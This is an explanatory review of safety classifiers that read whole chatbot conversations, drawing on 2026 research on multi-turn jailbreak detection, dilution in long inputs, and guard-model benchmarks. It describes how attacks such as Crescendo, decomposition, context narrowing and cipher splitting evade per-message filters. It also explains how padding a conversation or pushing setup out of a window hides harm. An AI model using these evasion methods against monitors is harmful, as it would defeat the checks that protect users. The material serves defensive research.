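# Safety classifiers that read whole conversations

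## Why a message can be harmless alone and harmful in its conversation

A safety classifier is a program that reads the text going into or out of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and estimates whether that text is harmful. Companies run classifiers alongside a chatbot because its training to refuse dangerous requests sometimes fails. Many classifiers are stateless, meaning they judge each message without any record of earlier ones. This takes little computation and works well on blunt requests, but it works badly when the harm lies in how several messages fit together. Researchers have therefore built classifiers that judge a message by the dialogue around it.

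### Where the classifier sits and how it decides

An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the model answers. It can stop a request early, but it has to predict what the answer would contain. An output classifier reads the response, and a streaming classifier reads it as the model writes, so it can cut the response off partway. A response is often hard to judge without the question, so some classifiers read both. The guard in *CompanionSafe* (2026), meant for companion chatbots, reads the latest reply and the dialogue that led to it, then returns "safe" or one of 13 categories of harm.

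Systems differ in how they respond to a flagged message. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, describe a guardrail's job as deciding whether to allow, refuse or moderate an interaction. The medical classifier that Sheoran and Hao (2026) tested in *MultiTurnPSB* responds more mildly. When it predicts harm, it puts a tag before the user's message that names the type of risk and the behavior expected of the chatbot. The chatbot then answers the tagged message, and nothing checks its answer.

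A classifier usually decides by comparing a score with a threshold. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard notation, in which $C_{\le t}$ is the conversation's prefix, meaning everything from its first turn up to turn $t$. The classifier turns the prefix into a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak (an attempt to manipulate the model into producing harmful content). It flags the conversation at the first turn where $p_t \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold chosen by the operator. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more people who have done nothing wrong.

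### Counting hits and false alarms

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, tested their classifier on 14,038 conversations. Their published rates imply these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak conversations | 5,391 | 465 | 5,856 |
| Safe conversations | 231 | 7,951 | 8,182 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, here 5,391 of 5,856, or 92.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 231 of 8,182, or 2.8%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 5,391 of 5,622, or 95.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.939.

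Precision and F1 depend on how common jailbreaks are in the data. Jailbreaks make up 42% of this test set. If they made up one conversation in a thousand, the same classifier, with the same recall and false-positive rate, would flag about 920 jailbreaks and 28,000 safe conversations per million, and its precision would fall to about 3%.

All of these figures apply to a single threshold. AUROC covers every threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC can make classifiers look more similar than they are in use. Hu and colleagues' full model reached an AUROC of 0.987, and a simpler version that averages over the turns reached 0.960. But at a threshold of 0.5, the simpler version caught only 75.6% of the jailbreaks and raised more false alarms than the full model.

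Overall accuracy is even less informative, because it doesn't separate missed harmful messages from false alarms. Sheoran and Hao tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, as a classifier of single messages. It put 82.3% of them in the right category and missed only 5.4% of the harmful ones, but it flagged 45 of the 100 harmless ones. Those harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that look unsafe on the surface, so ordinary traffic would probably set off fewer false alarms.

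### A dialogue that passes message by message

In an invented conversation of five turns, where a turn is one message by one speaker, a man writes that his aunt is 84, lives alone and forgets by evening what she signed that morning. He asks which signs of memory loss a doctor would look for. The chatbot answers and suggests an appointment. He then asks for a plain letter in which a homeowner gives her house to her nephew, and the chatbot drafts one. In the fifth turn, he asks the chatbot to change the layout by adding the heading "Garden service: yearly renewal" and moving the paragraph about the house to the back page.

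Each message looks harmless on its own. People worry about a relative's memory, people give houses to nephews, and the last message is a formatting request. Together, the messages show a man preparing to get a confused woman to sign away her home. Suppose a stateless classifier scores the five messages 0.05, 0.02, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.15. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags none of them. A classifier that reads the conversation so far at each message might give 0.05, 0.04, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.90, and flag the conversation before the chatbot answers the last request.

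Earlier messages can also show that a later one is harmless. If the man had opened by saying that he trains bank staff to spot fraud against old people and needs a sample document, the classifier should allow the fifth message. For this reason, Subramanian and colleagues paired attack conversations with benign ones that share the scenario and setup but continue toward a safe goal. A classifier that reacts only to alarming words will flag both conversations in a pair.

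A request can also become risky when nobody in the conversation means harm. For *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) wrote 195 everyday conversations with photographs in which an early action makes a later, ordinary request risky. In one, raw chicken touches a cutting board, and several turns later the user suggests making a cold tomato dish on the same board without confirming that it has been washed. The researchers tested 16 chatbots, not classifiers, and the chatbots handled between 2.9% and 92.7% of the conversations safely. The top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, was also the judge, which is a reason to be cautious about its exact score, but hardly a reason to doubt the whole range.

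### The formal condition

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this kind of failure Conversational Risk Accumulation and define it exactly. They count a user's message and the model's reply together as one turn, $t_i$, and call the sequence of turns a session, $S$. The label $y(S)$ is 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy. The function $g$ scores a turn from that turn alone, and $G$ scores it given all the turns before it. Risk has accumulated when

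$$y(S)=1, \qquad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau, \qquad \max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1\ldots i-1}) \ge \theta .$$

A session meets this condition when it is harmful, every turn scored on its own stays below the turn threshold $\tau$, and at least one score that uses the history reaches the session threshold $\theta$. The letter about the house meets it when messages are scored singly. That session is harmful, its highest stateless score is 0.15, and its highest score with history is 0.90.

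Whether a conversation meets the definition depends on the classifier that supplies $g$. Once the chatbot complies with the last request, the final user-and-reply pair contains a letter that gives away a house under a gardening heading, and a good stateless classifier might well flag that pair. The same conversation can therefore count as accumulated risk with a weak classifier but not with a strong one, or stop counting when the operator lowers $\tau$. The last part of the condition is also easy to satisfy as written, because it requires only that some $G$ exists, and a function that flags every session would qualify. A limit on how often $G$ may flag harmless sessions would make this part harder to satisfy. Mishra and colleagues measure that rate for the scoring system they built on the definition.

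Language models' internal activations provide some evidence that a conversation's history carries information the latest message lacks. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) ran automated attacks against three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the end of the user's latest message and measured how well a single direction in those activations separated harmful conversations from benign ones. The separation was best when the model had the full conversation. It generally got worse when they removed the history, and also when they kept all the text but put it into one user message, so the order of the speakers seems to matter as well as the words. The result is a correlation in small models, and it describes the attacked model's own activations, so a separate classifier reading the same text may detect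 more or less.

### How attackers spread a request over a conversation

Published detection results often name the attacks behind them, and a handful of families come up again and again.

In gradual escalation, the attacker begins with harmless or faintly suspicious requests and moves toward the harmful goal in small steps. The best-known automated version is Crescendo, by Russinovich and colleagues. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes it as an attack in which no single turn looks unsafe and the harmful content arrives only after enough shared context has built up. When the model refuses, the attacker deletes the refused turn from the model's context and tries again. A classifier that reads only that context will therefore miss the refused turn, which it could detect by keeping its own log of what the user sent.

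Husieva and Alvarez describe ActorAttack, by Ren and colleagues, as building a network of fictional actors linked to the harmful goal, then asking questions about them that draw out the harmful content late in the conversation. In X-Teaming, by Rahman and colleagues, several cooperating AI agents write an explicit plan for reaching the goal and then carry it out turn by turn. Husieva and Alvarez found that a direction that separated harmful from benign conversations under one of these attacks worked less well under the others, and that transfer was weakest when X-Teaming was involved. A classifier that detects Crescendo well may therefore still miss a planned attack.

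Other attackers repeat a refused request in a new frame, such as urgency, a claim of authority or an appeal to pity. Ordinary people do this too. Sheoran and Hao started from 466 medical questions of the kind a patient might ask and had a language model push back for three more rounds. GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe answers to 34.8% of the first messages and 78.8% of the fourth. With the same attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 31.8% to 4.1%, so persistence by itself can make a model more careful. The judge read only the current message and reply, so it could not detect harm that builds up over several replies, and the true figures may be higher.

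In decomposition, an attacker splits a harmful goal into questions that are each less harmful than the whole, then assembles the answers. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) treats this as one of the main multi-turn strategies. The questions may not escalate, so the last can be as bland as the first, and a reader can recognize the goal only by considering the answers together.

A conversation can discuss a sensitive subject at a harmless level until the final message asks the model to turn that discussion into something usable. Hu and colleagues call this context narrowing. *UniGuard* (2026) has a similar category for rewriting, translating, summarizing or formatting risky content in a way that preserves or increases its harmful use. The final message can be very short and contain no sensitive words, so a stateless input classifier gets almost no evidence of harm from it.

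Real conversations mix these tactics. *TRACE* (2026) lists eleven manipulation cues, including building rapport and exploiting something the model conceded in an earlier refusal. Reading more context may also make detection worse when an attacker puts a single openly harmful message deep inside a long, innocent conversation. A stateless classifier can catch that message easily, but a classifier that reads the whole conversation may miss it because of the surrounding text, an effect known as dilution.

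A classifier's overall recall can be high even when its recall on rarer families of jailbreak is low. Hu and colleagues trained their classifier on 48,339 jailbreak conversations. In half of them, the user wraps the request in a persona, a story or an academic pretext. About 10% start on a benign topic and escalate gradually, 4% use decomposition, and 0.5% use context narrowing.

### What the classifier can read

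A classifier that takes the dialogue into account needs some version of the dialogue as its input, and there are three common choices.

The most direct input is the full transcript, every turn from the first to the current one. Long transcripts take a lot of computation, however, because the usual kind of model compares every token (a word or piece of a word) with every other. Hu and colleagues give the example of 24 turns at 256 tokens each, which makes 6,144 tokens and about 37.7 million comparisons in every layer of the model. Doubling the length would quadruple the comparisons. In practice, the "full" transcript is often cut to a maximum length. Hu and colleagues' own classifier keeps only the most recent 24 turns, although the longest conversation in their test set has 102.

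A rolling window keeps only the last few turns, so the compute needed for each check stays steady however long the conversation runs, but earlier context is lost. In the invented dialogue, the last three turns contain the letter and its false heading but not the mention of the aunt's failing memory. The classifier's input would include an odd document but nothing about who is supposed to sign it.

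A dialogue state is a compact record, either a written summary or a list of numbers, that the system updates at each turn. *DeepContext* (2026) carries forward 2,048 numbers whether the conversation has run for five turns or five hundred. A state can retain some information from the first turn long after that turn has fallen outside a window. But each update keeps some details and drops others before it is clear which will matter. For example, a remark about an aunt's poor memory looks like small talk until the letter appears later in the conversation.

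Giving a model the whole conversation does not ensure that it uses the earlier turns. Hu and colleagues gave the last four turns of each conversation to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and it caught 36.2% of the jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of 3.4%. When the same model examined the whole conversation from three angles and took a majority vote, it caught 37.0% with a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The extra turns helped very little, though the comparison is not clean because the two set-ups asked the model different questions.

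## Choosing which turns the classifier reads

Whoever builds a classifier for conversations has to decide how many turns it reads and whose turns they are. Each option catches some attacks and misses others:

| Input | What the classifier can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The current message | A blunt request at any point in the conversation | Harm that depends on anything said earlier |
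| The last *k* turns | A harmful request and its setup, if both fall inside the window | A request whose setup is older than the window |
| The full transcript | Parts of a harmful goal that lie far apart | A short harmful passage among a lot of harmless text |
| The user's turns only | Stated aims, instructions split over several messages, pressure after a refusal | Harmful material that only the model has written |
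| Both speakers' turns | Whatever the model has already given away, as well as what the user asked | A short user message among long replies |

An operator chooses both how much text the classifier reads and whose, for example the user's last three messages. Too little text can cause false alarms. If a user explains that he trains bank staff ten turns before he asks for a sample document, a five-turn window leaves out the explanation, and the classifier may flag the request. A fixed window is also easy to exploit, because an attacker who guesses its size can add enough small talk before the request to push the setup out of the window.

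In experiments, classifiers often do worse with the full transcript of both speakers than with shorter inputs, even though the full transcript contains everything the shorter inputs do. *DeepContext*, for instance, reports that none of four language models detected attacks better with the full transcript than with the last five turns.

### How harmless text hides a harmful passage

Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured dilution directly. They took short texts labeled "safe" or "unsafe" from 17 public test sets and placed each one inside neutral text. They then checked whether guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, still gave the right answer. They tested eight total lengths, doubling from 256 to 32,768 words. They took the neutral text from English Wikipedia and removed every passage that any of several guard models flagged. The labeled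 text went at the start, the end or one of three points in between.

The researchers tested 13 guard models, but they count 15 because they tested two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. Between the shortest and the longest inputs, average recall on unsafe text fell by 50 points, while the share of safe text that the models labeled correctly fell by only 1.3 points. Long inputs therefore mostly push guard models toward labeling text "safe".

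The size of the drop varies widely between models. Recall fell from 83.7% to 68.9% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and from 66.1% to 14.5% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. WildGuard fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, partly because about 40% of its outputs at the longest length fit neither label, and Chen and colleagues counted those as wrong. Llama Guard 3 already caught only 37.7% of the unsafe texts at 1,024 words, a length that a few long chatbot replies would fill.

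Adding neutral text changes two things at once, because it makes the input longer and makes the harmful text a smaller part of it. To separate these effects, the researchers ran a control in which they filled the space with copies of the harmful text. The input still grew, but all of it was harmful. Averaged over the 13 models in their strict settings, recall changed as follows:

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words |
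|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| Copies of the harmful text | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Length alone lowered detection by about 18 points, compared with 51 when the harmful text was also diluted. The control may understate the effect of length, since every copy gives the model another chance to notice the harm. Still, the gap is wide, and the results by share of text are consistent with it. The models caught 73.7% of cases when the harmful text made up at least half of a prompt, and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%.

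Guard models also caught harmful text more often at the start or end of the input than in the middle. For prompts, this advantage grew from 6.7 points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384. The newest message in a conversation always comes last, so a harmful one should be easier to catch than a setup halfway through a long conversation. But the advantage of coming last did not hold at every length. At 32,768 words, recall for prompts with the harmful text at the very end dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%.

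The topic of the neutral filler made a smaller difference. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the filler was about the same subject as the harmful text, so conversation on that subject may hide a harmful request slightly less well than unrelated conversation would.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues then looked inside six of the models to find out why recall falls. A guard model of this type produces its verdict at the end of the text, where it gives each earlier token an attention weight. Tokens with more weight have more influence on the verdict. The weights add up to one, so neutral text takes a larger share as it grows. The attention on the harmful text was three to five times smaller at 32,768 words than at 256.

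The model next computes a raw score, called a logit, for each word it could output. The difference between the scores for the two verdicts is the margin:

$$\text{margin} = \ell(\text{unsafe}) - \ell(\text{safe})$$

A positive margin means the model answers "unsafe". As the neutral text grew, the average margin on harmful texts shrank in all six models, and many margins fell below zero in several of them. When the filler was copies of the harmful text instead, attention on that text rose, and most models' margins held steady or increased slightly.

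After controlling for length, the researchers found that attention correlated with the margin at 0.65, and the margin with recall at 0.83, across the six models and eight lengths. Because these correlations can't establish a cause, they also hid everything except the harmful text from the models, which raised recall on long inputs from 47.8% to 70.2%. Keeping the same amount of randomly chosen filler instead lowered recall to 24.0%, so shortening the input helps only if the harmful text remains.

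In their other intervention, the researchers changed the attention itself. A language model has many attention heads, units that each distribute attention differently, and a small group of them concentrated on the harmful text at every length. The researchers selected the 5% of heads that did this most and multiplied their attention to the harmful text by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads did not improve it. This suggests that the selected heads contribute to detection, but boosting them recovers less than a third as much recall as hiding the filler.

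### Cutting up the text or sharpening attention

The same researchers tested two remedies that need no retraining. One, chunked detection, divides the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard model on each piece, and flags the whole input if the model flags any piece. A 20-word threat makes up about 0.06% of a 32,768-word text but about 16% of a 128-word piece.

Attention-head sharpening changes only selected heads inside the model. A head turns a relevance score for each token into attention weights. Sharpening first divides those scores by a number $\tau$ below 1, which widens the gaps between them. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, they get 73% and 27% of the attention between them. With $\tau = 0.5$, the scores become 4 and 2, and the weights become 88% and 12%. The selected heads still give the harmful text more weight than the filler at every length, so sharpening increases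 an existing difference.

The researchers chose the piece size or the sharpening strength from a lookup table, based on the input's length and whether it was a prompt or a response. They used either method only when the guard model had judged the text safe on a normal first pass. Over five test sets, chunked detection raised the six models' average score by 21.8 points and sharpening raised it by 12.6. (The score is F1 on three sets and recall on the two that contain only attacks.) Weak guard models gained most. Chunking added 40 points for Nvidia's Nemotron Guard V3 and nothing for PolyGuard, which already handled long text well.

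Both methods cause more false alarms. On the main test, chunking raised the false-positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%, and sharpening raised it to 21.9%. With chunking, each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If each piece had an independent 0.2% chance of setting one off, a text of 512 pieces would do so about 64% of the time. In the experiment, the models flagged 75.5% of safe 32,768-word texts cut into 64-word pieces. With 512-word pieces, they flagged 34.9%, which is still too many for most uses.

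At the longest length, chunked detection also processed nearly three times as many tokens as a single reading, while sharpening processed 1.8 times as many. But sharpening requires access to the model's internals, so operators who rent a guard model through an API can't use it.

Wikipedia articles are not much like chats, but the researchers also tested other filler, including real conversations from WildChat, a collection of logged exchanges with ChatGPT. With that filler, the six models' average recall fell from 68.7% at 256 words to 44.0% at 2,048 and 27.3% at 32,768. The design implies only 50 harmful cases per length, so each figure is rough, but a drop of 41 points is far more than chance would produce. F1 on this filler rose from 47.0 to 71.0 with chunking and to 59.0 with sharpening.

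Dilution therefore affects chat text as well. The results are harder to apply to gradual escalation because the harm in these tests is open. The tests use a complete harmful text in one place or, in one of the attack sets, many openly harmful examples in a row. An escalating attack may contain no such passage. If a remark about an aunt's failing memory falls in one chunk and the letter giving away her house falls in another, the guard model may pass both. Chunking would then make a classifier that reads the whole conversation almost stateless again.

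### A detector that works best on single messages

Dilution also appears in GradSafe, a detector by Xie and colleagues with a quite different design. It adds the word "Sure" after a user's prompt and computes a gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients in a small set of parameters. GradSafe averages the gradients of known unsafe prompts into a reference direction and scores a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its gradient and that reference.

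GradSafe was a method for single prompts, and *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* extends it to dialogue. The researchers dropped the assistant's turns, moved a window of $W$ user messages along the conversation, and kept the highest score:

$$S_W = \max_t \, S(h_{t-W+1}, \ldots, h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the user's message number $t$, and $S$ is the GradSafe score of the messages in the window joined together. The researchers also scored all the user's messages as a single text. They compared 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people with 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar length, and then replaced the human attacks with 149 successful Crescendo conversations. The AUROC figures were:

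| User messages read together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B | Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.564 | 0.365 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 | 0.305 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 | 0.301 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.316 |

For the human attacks on Llama, shorter windows worked better. At a threshold that flagged 10% of the ordinary conversations, the single-message version caught 50.8% of the attacks and the full-history version caught 32.0%. The difference was larger in conversations with seven or more user messages, where the AUROC was 0.862 for single messages and 0.741 for the full history. The researchers attribute the difference to dilution, since each harmless message adds a gradient that points away from the unsafe reference.

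On Qwen2.5, though, the full history did best, so shorter inputs aren't always better, even for this one method. No setting was far above chance with that model. GradSafe's design may also favor single messages, because its reference direction comes from single unsafe prompts, which look more like one message than like seven joined together. The researchers tried a reference built from multi-turn attacks, and it did no better (0.751 against 0.781), but that pilot had only 20 attacks and 20 harmless conversations, too few to be conclusive.

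The choice of harmless conversations mattered much more than the window. In an earlier test, the researchers used 183 harmless conversations written by a language model, mostly short exchanges about topics like cooking and travel. On that set, the three-message window reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Llama, but its best threshold flagged 90.9% of the WildChat conversations, compared with 8.7% of the artificial ones. Some of the WildChat flags are arguably correct, because the researchers found jailbreak templates and role-play safety tests in that sample and left them in as harmless. Those are unlikely to account for most of the flags, so an operator who chose a window and threshold using the artificial set would flag most harmless conversations from real users.

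The AUROC of 0.305 on Crescendo is worse than guessing, since a successful attack scored lower than an ordinary conversation about 70% of the time. Length may explain some of this. Taking the highest of many window scores tends to give long conversations higher scores, and the attacks averaged about three user messages, while 1,260 of the 2,000 ordinary conversations had more than three. But the full-history version, which gives each conversation only one score, still reached just 0.316, so most of the failure probably comes from the messages themselves.

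### A case where the history helps

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, got the opposite result with another kind of classifier. They began with an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, and trained it so that texts with the same label end up close together and texts with different labels end up far apart. They then grouped the harmful examples into clusters, did the same for the harmless ones, and used the center of each cluster as a prototype. The classifier measures the distance from a new text to the nearest harmful prototype, $d_h$, and to the nearest harmless one, $d_b$. Its score is

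$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how sharply the score changes with distance. A text halfway between the two prototypes scores 0.5, and one nearer the harmful prototype scores higher.

They tested it on conversations from a dataset by Gibbs and colleagues, in which attackers hide harmful words behind a cipher and spread the instructions over several user messages. One message might explain that an innocent word stands for a dangerous one, and a later message might use the innocent word in a request. The classifier checked the conversation at every user message, reading either that message alone or all the user's messages so far, and a single flag counted against the whole conversation. The test set had 896 conversations, and the published rates imply these counts:

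| Text read at each check | Harmful conversations missed, of 568 | Harmless conversations flagged, of 328 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | 36 | 168 | 77.2% |
| All user messages so far | 24 | 72 | 89.3% |

Reading the full history prevented 12 misses and 96 false alarms, so it mostly helped harmless users. The false-positive rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0%. Among the 168 plainly harmless conversations, false alarms dropped from 48 to zero. The other 160 used toxic words for harmless purposes, and the classifier still flagged 72 of them with the full history.

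Qiu and Li refined the encoder in five rounds. Before the first round, the classifier flagged every conversation, with or without the history. After each round, adding the history improved accuracy by 8.9 to 12.6 points and lowered the false-positive rate, but in two of the five rounds the classifier missed more attacks with the history than without it. These results are fairly consistent evidence that history reduces false alarms, but weak evidence that it helps catch more attacks.

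The comparison also favors the history because Qiu and Li had set the classifier's threshold on complete prompts, each containing the whole request. Taken together, the messages so far look more like such a prompt as the conversation goes on, while a single message looks like a fragment. A classifier trained and calibrated on single messages might have done better on them.

That probably explains much of the conflict with the gradient results. GradSafe on Llama was built from single prompts and the prototypes from complete multi-part instructions, and each detector did best on text that resembled its examples. The attacks also differ. A cipher is meaningless without its key, so a classifier needs the earlier message to understand the later one. A jailbreak written by hand often has recognizable signs in a single message, and including more of the conversation only surrounds them with other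 text.

### What the assistant's replies add

GradSafe and the prototype classifier both read only the user's messages. This loses little information in the cipher attacks, because the user supplies the key and the coded request, but it loses a great deal in Crescendo. The title of Russinovich and colleagues' paper on Crescendo, "Great, now write an article about that," is a typical line from the attack, and "that" refers to something the chatbot wrote. Without the chatbot's reply, the message is a friendly request for an article on an unknown subject.

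*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports the same pattern throughout the successful Crescendo conversations. The attacker opens with a historical, fictional or policy question in neutral, formal language and rarely states the harmful request, and the harmful content appears in the model's answers. Ordinary WildChat users can be emotional, crude or interested in touchy subjects, which may explain why their messages scored higher than the attacks. Llama Guard 3 had the same problem when it read only the user's messages from these conversations, with an AUROC of 0.148 for three-message windows. Meta designed it to check responses as well as prompts, so this result is better evidence of how little the user's messages reveal than of how well Llama Guard 3 works.

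The researchers left out the replies because they wanted to stop an attack before the model produces anything harmful. That is a good reason not to wait for the next reply, but a classifier can still read the earlier ones without any delay. When the user sends a third message, for example, two replies already exist. A classifier that reads them would miss an attack that gets all its harmful content in a single final answer, but an attack that collects the material piece by piece would leave evidence in the earlier replies.

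*THRD* (2026), a defense that adds checks around a chatbot without training a new model, relies on this kind of evidence. It argues that a reply that helps an attacker a little rarely breaks a safety rule by itself, but shows that the conversation is moving toward harm. It also cites earlier work in which models recognized harmful text more reliably when evaluating it than when writing it.

Some support comes from Husieva and Alvarez, who also attacked Llama 3.1 8B with Crescendo but gave the model both sides of the conversation. The model's internal activations separated harmful conversations from harmless ones better as the attack progressed, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. This contrasts sharply with the GradSafe result, but the replies are only one of several differences between the experiments. Husieva and Alvarez learned what to look for from multi-turn attacks of the same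 kind. The same automated process also produced both the attacks and the harmless dialogues, so the two groups may have been easier to tell apart than they would be in real traffic.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) offers a more controlled comparison, though outside safety. It tests whether a model can detect contradictions in a user's requirements, such as a later request that conflicts with an earlier one. The researchers either kept the assistant's replies whole, trimmed each to its beginning and end, or replaced each with a placeholder. Using placeholders lowered F1 by 1.8 to 2.5 points compared with trimming, depending on how the model had been trained. Keeping replies whole gave no benefit over trimming them.

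Replies mattered even in that task, where the contradiction lies entirely between things the user said. They should matter more when the harm is in the replies. Chatbot answers are often much longer than the messages that prompt them, so cutting out the middle of each answer can limit dilution, but this is riskier for a safety classifier. An answer often opens with a courtesy and closes with a caveat or an offer of more help, so the dangerous steps would be in the part that was cut.

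### Early turns against late ones

A classifier that reads only the last few turns can't use evidence from earlier ones, but reading a long transcript makes it less sensitive to the late turns. Which problem is worse depends on the attack, and an operator can't know in advance which kind of attack to expect.

The classifier could read the latest exchange and the whole conversation separately and flag the user if either score crosses its threshold. Chen and colleagues did something similar, applying chunking only to texts that had passed a full reading. But harmless users would then have to pass both checks, so the operator would have to raise both thresholds to keep the overall false-positive rate the same, and would lose some recall. The recurrent encoder in *DeepContext* and the hierarchical one built by Hu and colleagues instead compress each turn, so that earlier turns can stay in the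 input without their full text.

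## Using an existing open guard model on conversations

An operator who doesn't want to train a classifier can download one. Meta, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI have all released guard models that anyone can run on their own computers. Several of these models accept a whole conversation, but they may not have learned to detect an attack spread over many turns. Published test results on such attacks vary widely. In one test, a Qwen3Guard model from Alibaba caught 36% of multi-turn jailbreaks. In another, a much smaller Qwen3Guard model gave attacks higher scores than harmless conversations almost every time.

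### What the model reads and what it labels

A guard model takes its input in a fixed template, with slots for the policy and the conversation. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the template for Llama Guard 4. The template contains a list of unsafe content categories, the conversation with each speaker marked, and then an instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from either the user or the chatbot, whichever the operator specifies. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if the message is unsafe, lists the categories. Meta's template for Llama Guard 2 ends with the same instruction. According to Mishra and colleagues, the first Llama Guard also judged prompts and responses inside a multi-turn template.

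The earlier turns are therefore only context for the last one. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in the fourth turn, and the user thanks it and asks for a soup recipe. A Llama Guard model that follows its template should label the recipe request "safe", so the operator has to run it on every message and keep the results. The choice of speaker also matters, because in the invented conversation about the aunt's house, the disguised letter is in the reply, and the user's last message only asks for formatting.

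Meta's instructions for Llama Guard 3 allow images in a multi-turn conversation, but the model evaluates only one image per prompt. If a chat contained several images, an operator would have to check them one at a time.

WildGuard, from the Allen Institute, classifies whether a request is harmful, whether the response refuses it, and whether the response is harmful. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) treat refusal separately in *WILDGUARD* because a harmless response may or may not be a refusal. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, for example, an answer and a refusal are both harmless. In a conversation, the refusal label could help an operator notice a user who keeps rewording a request that the chatbot has turned down.

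WildGuard's training data show why accepting a dialogue isn't enough. Rao and colleagues trained the model on 48,783 prompts alone and 37,976 prompts paired with a response. Many of the prompts are jailbreaks that combine two to seven tactics from real users' attempts. Each jailbreak puts all its tactics into a single prompt, whereas Crescendo spreads its attack over many prompts.

The multilingual part of Llama Guard 3's training data included both single-turn and multi-turn conversations between people and AI, according to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalog entry for the model. The multi-turn conversations could be ordinary chat, or small talk followed by a blunt request, so their inclusion is no evidence that the model learned to detect escalation.

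### Scores on single exchanges

A guard model that misses openly harmful prompts is unlikely to do well on disguised ones, so single-exchange scores are a reasonable first filter. *TRACE*, a benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues, has 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and 5,000 responses from four models. The guard models read either a prompt by itself or a prompt with one response. Their F1 scores, in percent, include these:

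| Guard model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 73.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 66.5 | 62.9 |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | 9 billion | 60.5 | 57.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 86.4 | 69.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 20 billion | 87.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 85.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.4 | 83.6 |

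Three large language models labeled the data by majority vote. One was a Qwen model, which may have helped Qwen3Guard a little. Even so, the gaps between model families are large, as is the gap between the two sizes of Llama Guard 3.

Neither *DeepContext* nor Mishra and colleagues included ShieldGemma, WildGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard in their multi-turn comparisons. In Chen and colleagues' long-text tests, gpt-oss-safeguard held up far better than WildGuard, so operators who use WildGuard on conversations should keep the input short.

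### Nine tools on 210 jailbreaks

*DeepContext* compares its own system with nine existing tools on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. The jailbreaks, 35 from each of six collections, include both human and automated attacks. Half have seven turns or more, and the longest has 49. The harmless conversations are shorter, with a median of four turns. They cover general chat, requests to follow detailed instructions, and conversations in which a model calls software functions.

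The researchers gave the language models among the tools either the last five turns or the full transcript. The recall and turns-to-detection figures below correspond to the main F1 score, which for those models matches the five-turn setting. The paper does not report false-positive rates, so the rates given here are estimates based on its precision and recall.

| Tool | F1 | F1, full transcript | Recall | False-positive rate | Mean turns to detection |
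|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext's own system | 0.84 | – | 0.83 | 4% | 4.24 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 0.67 | – | 0.60 | 5% | 5.83 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 3% | 5.03 |
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 3% | 5.73 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 0.58 | – | 0.54 | 8% | 4.56 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 2% | 3.12 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6% | 6.09 |
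| Amazon's Prompt Attack Guardrails | 0.38 | – | 0.40 | 19% | 5.61 |
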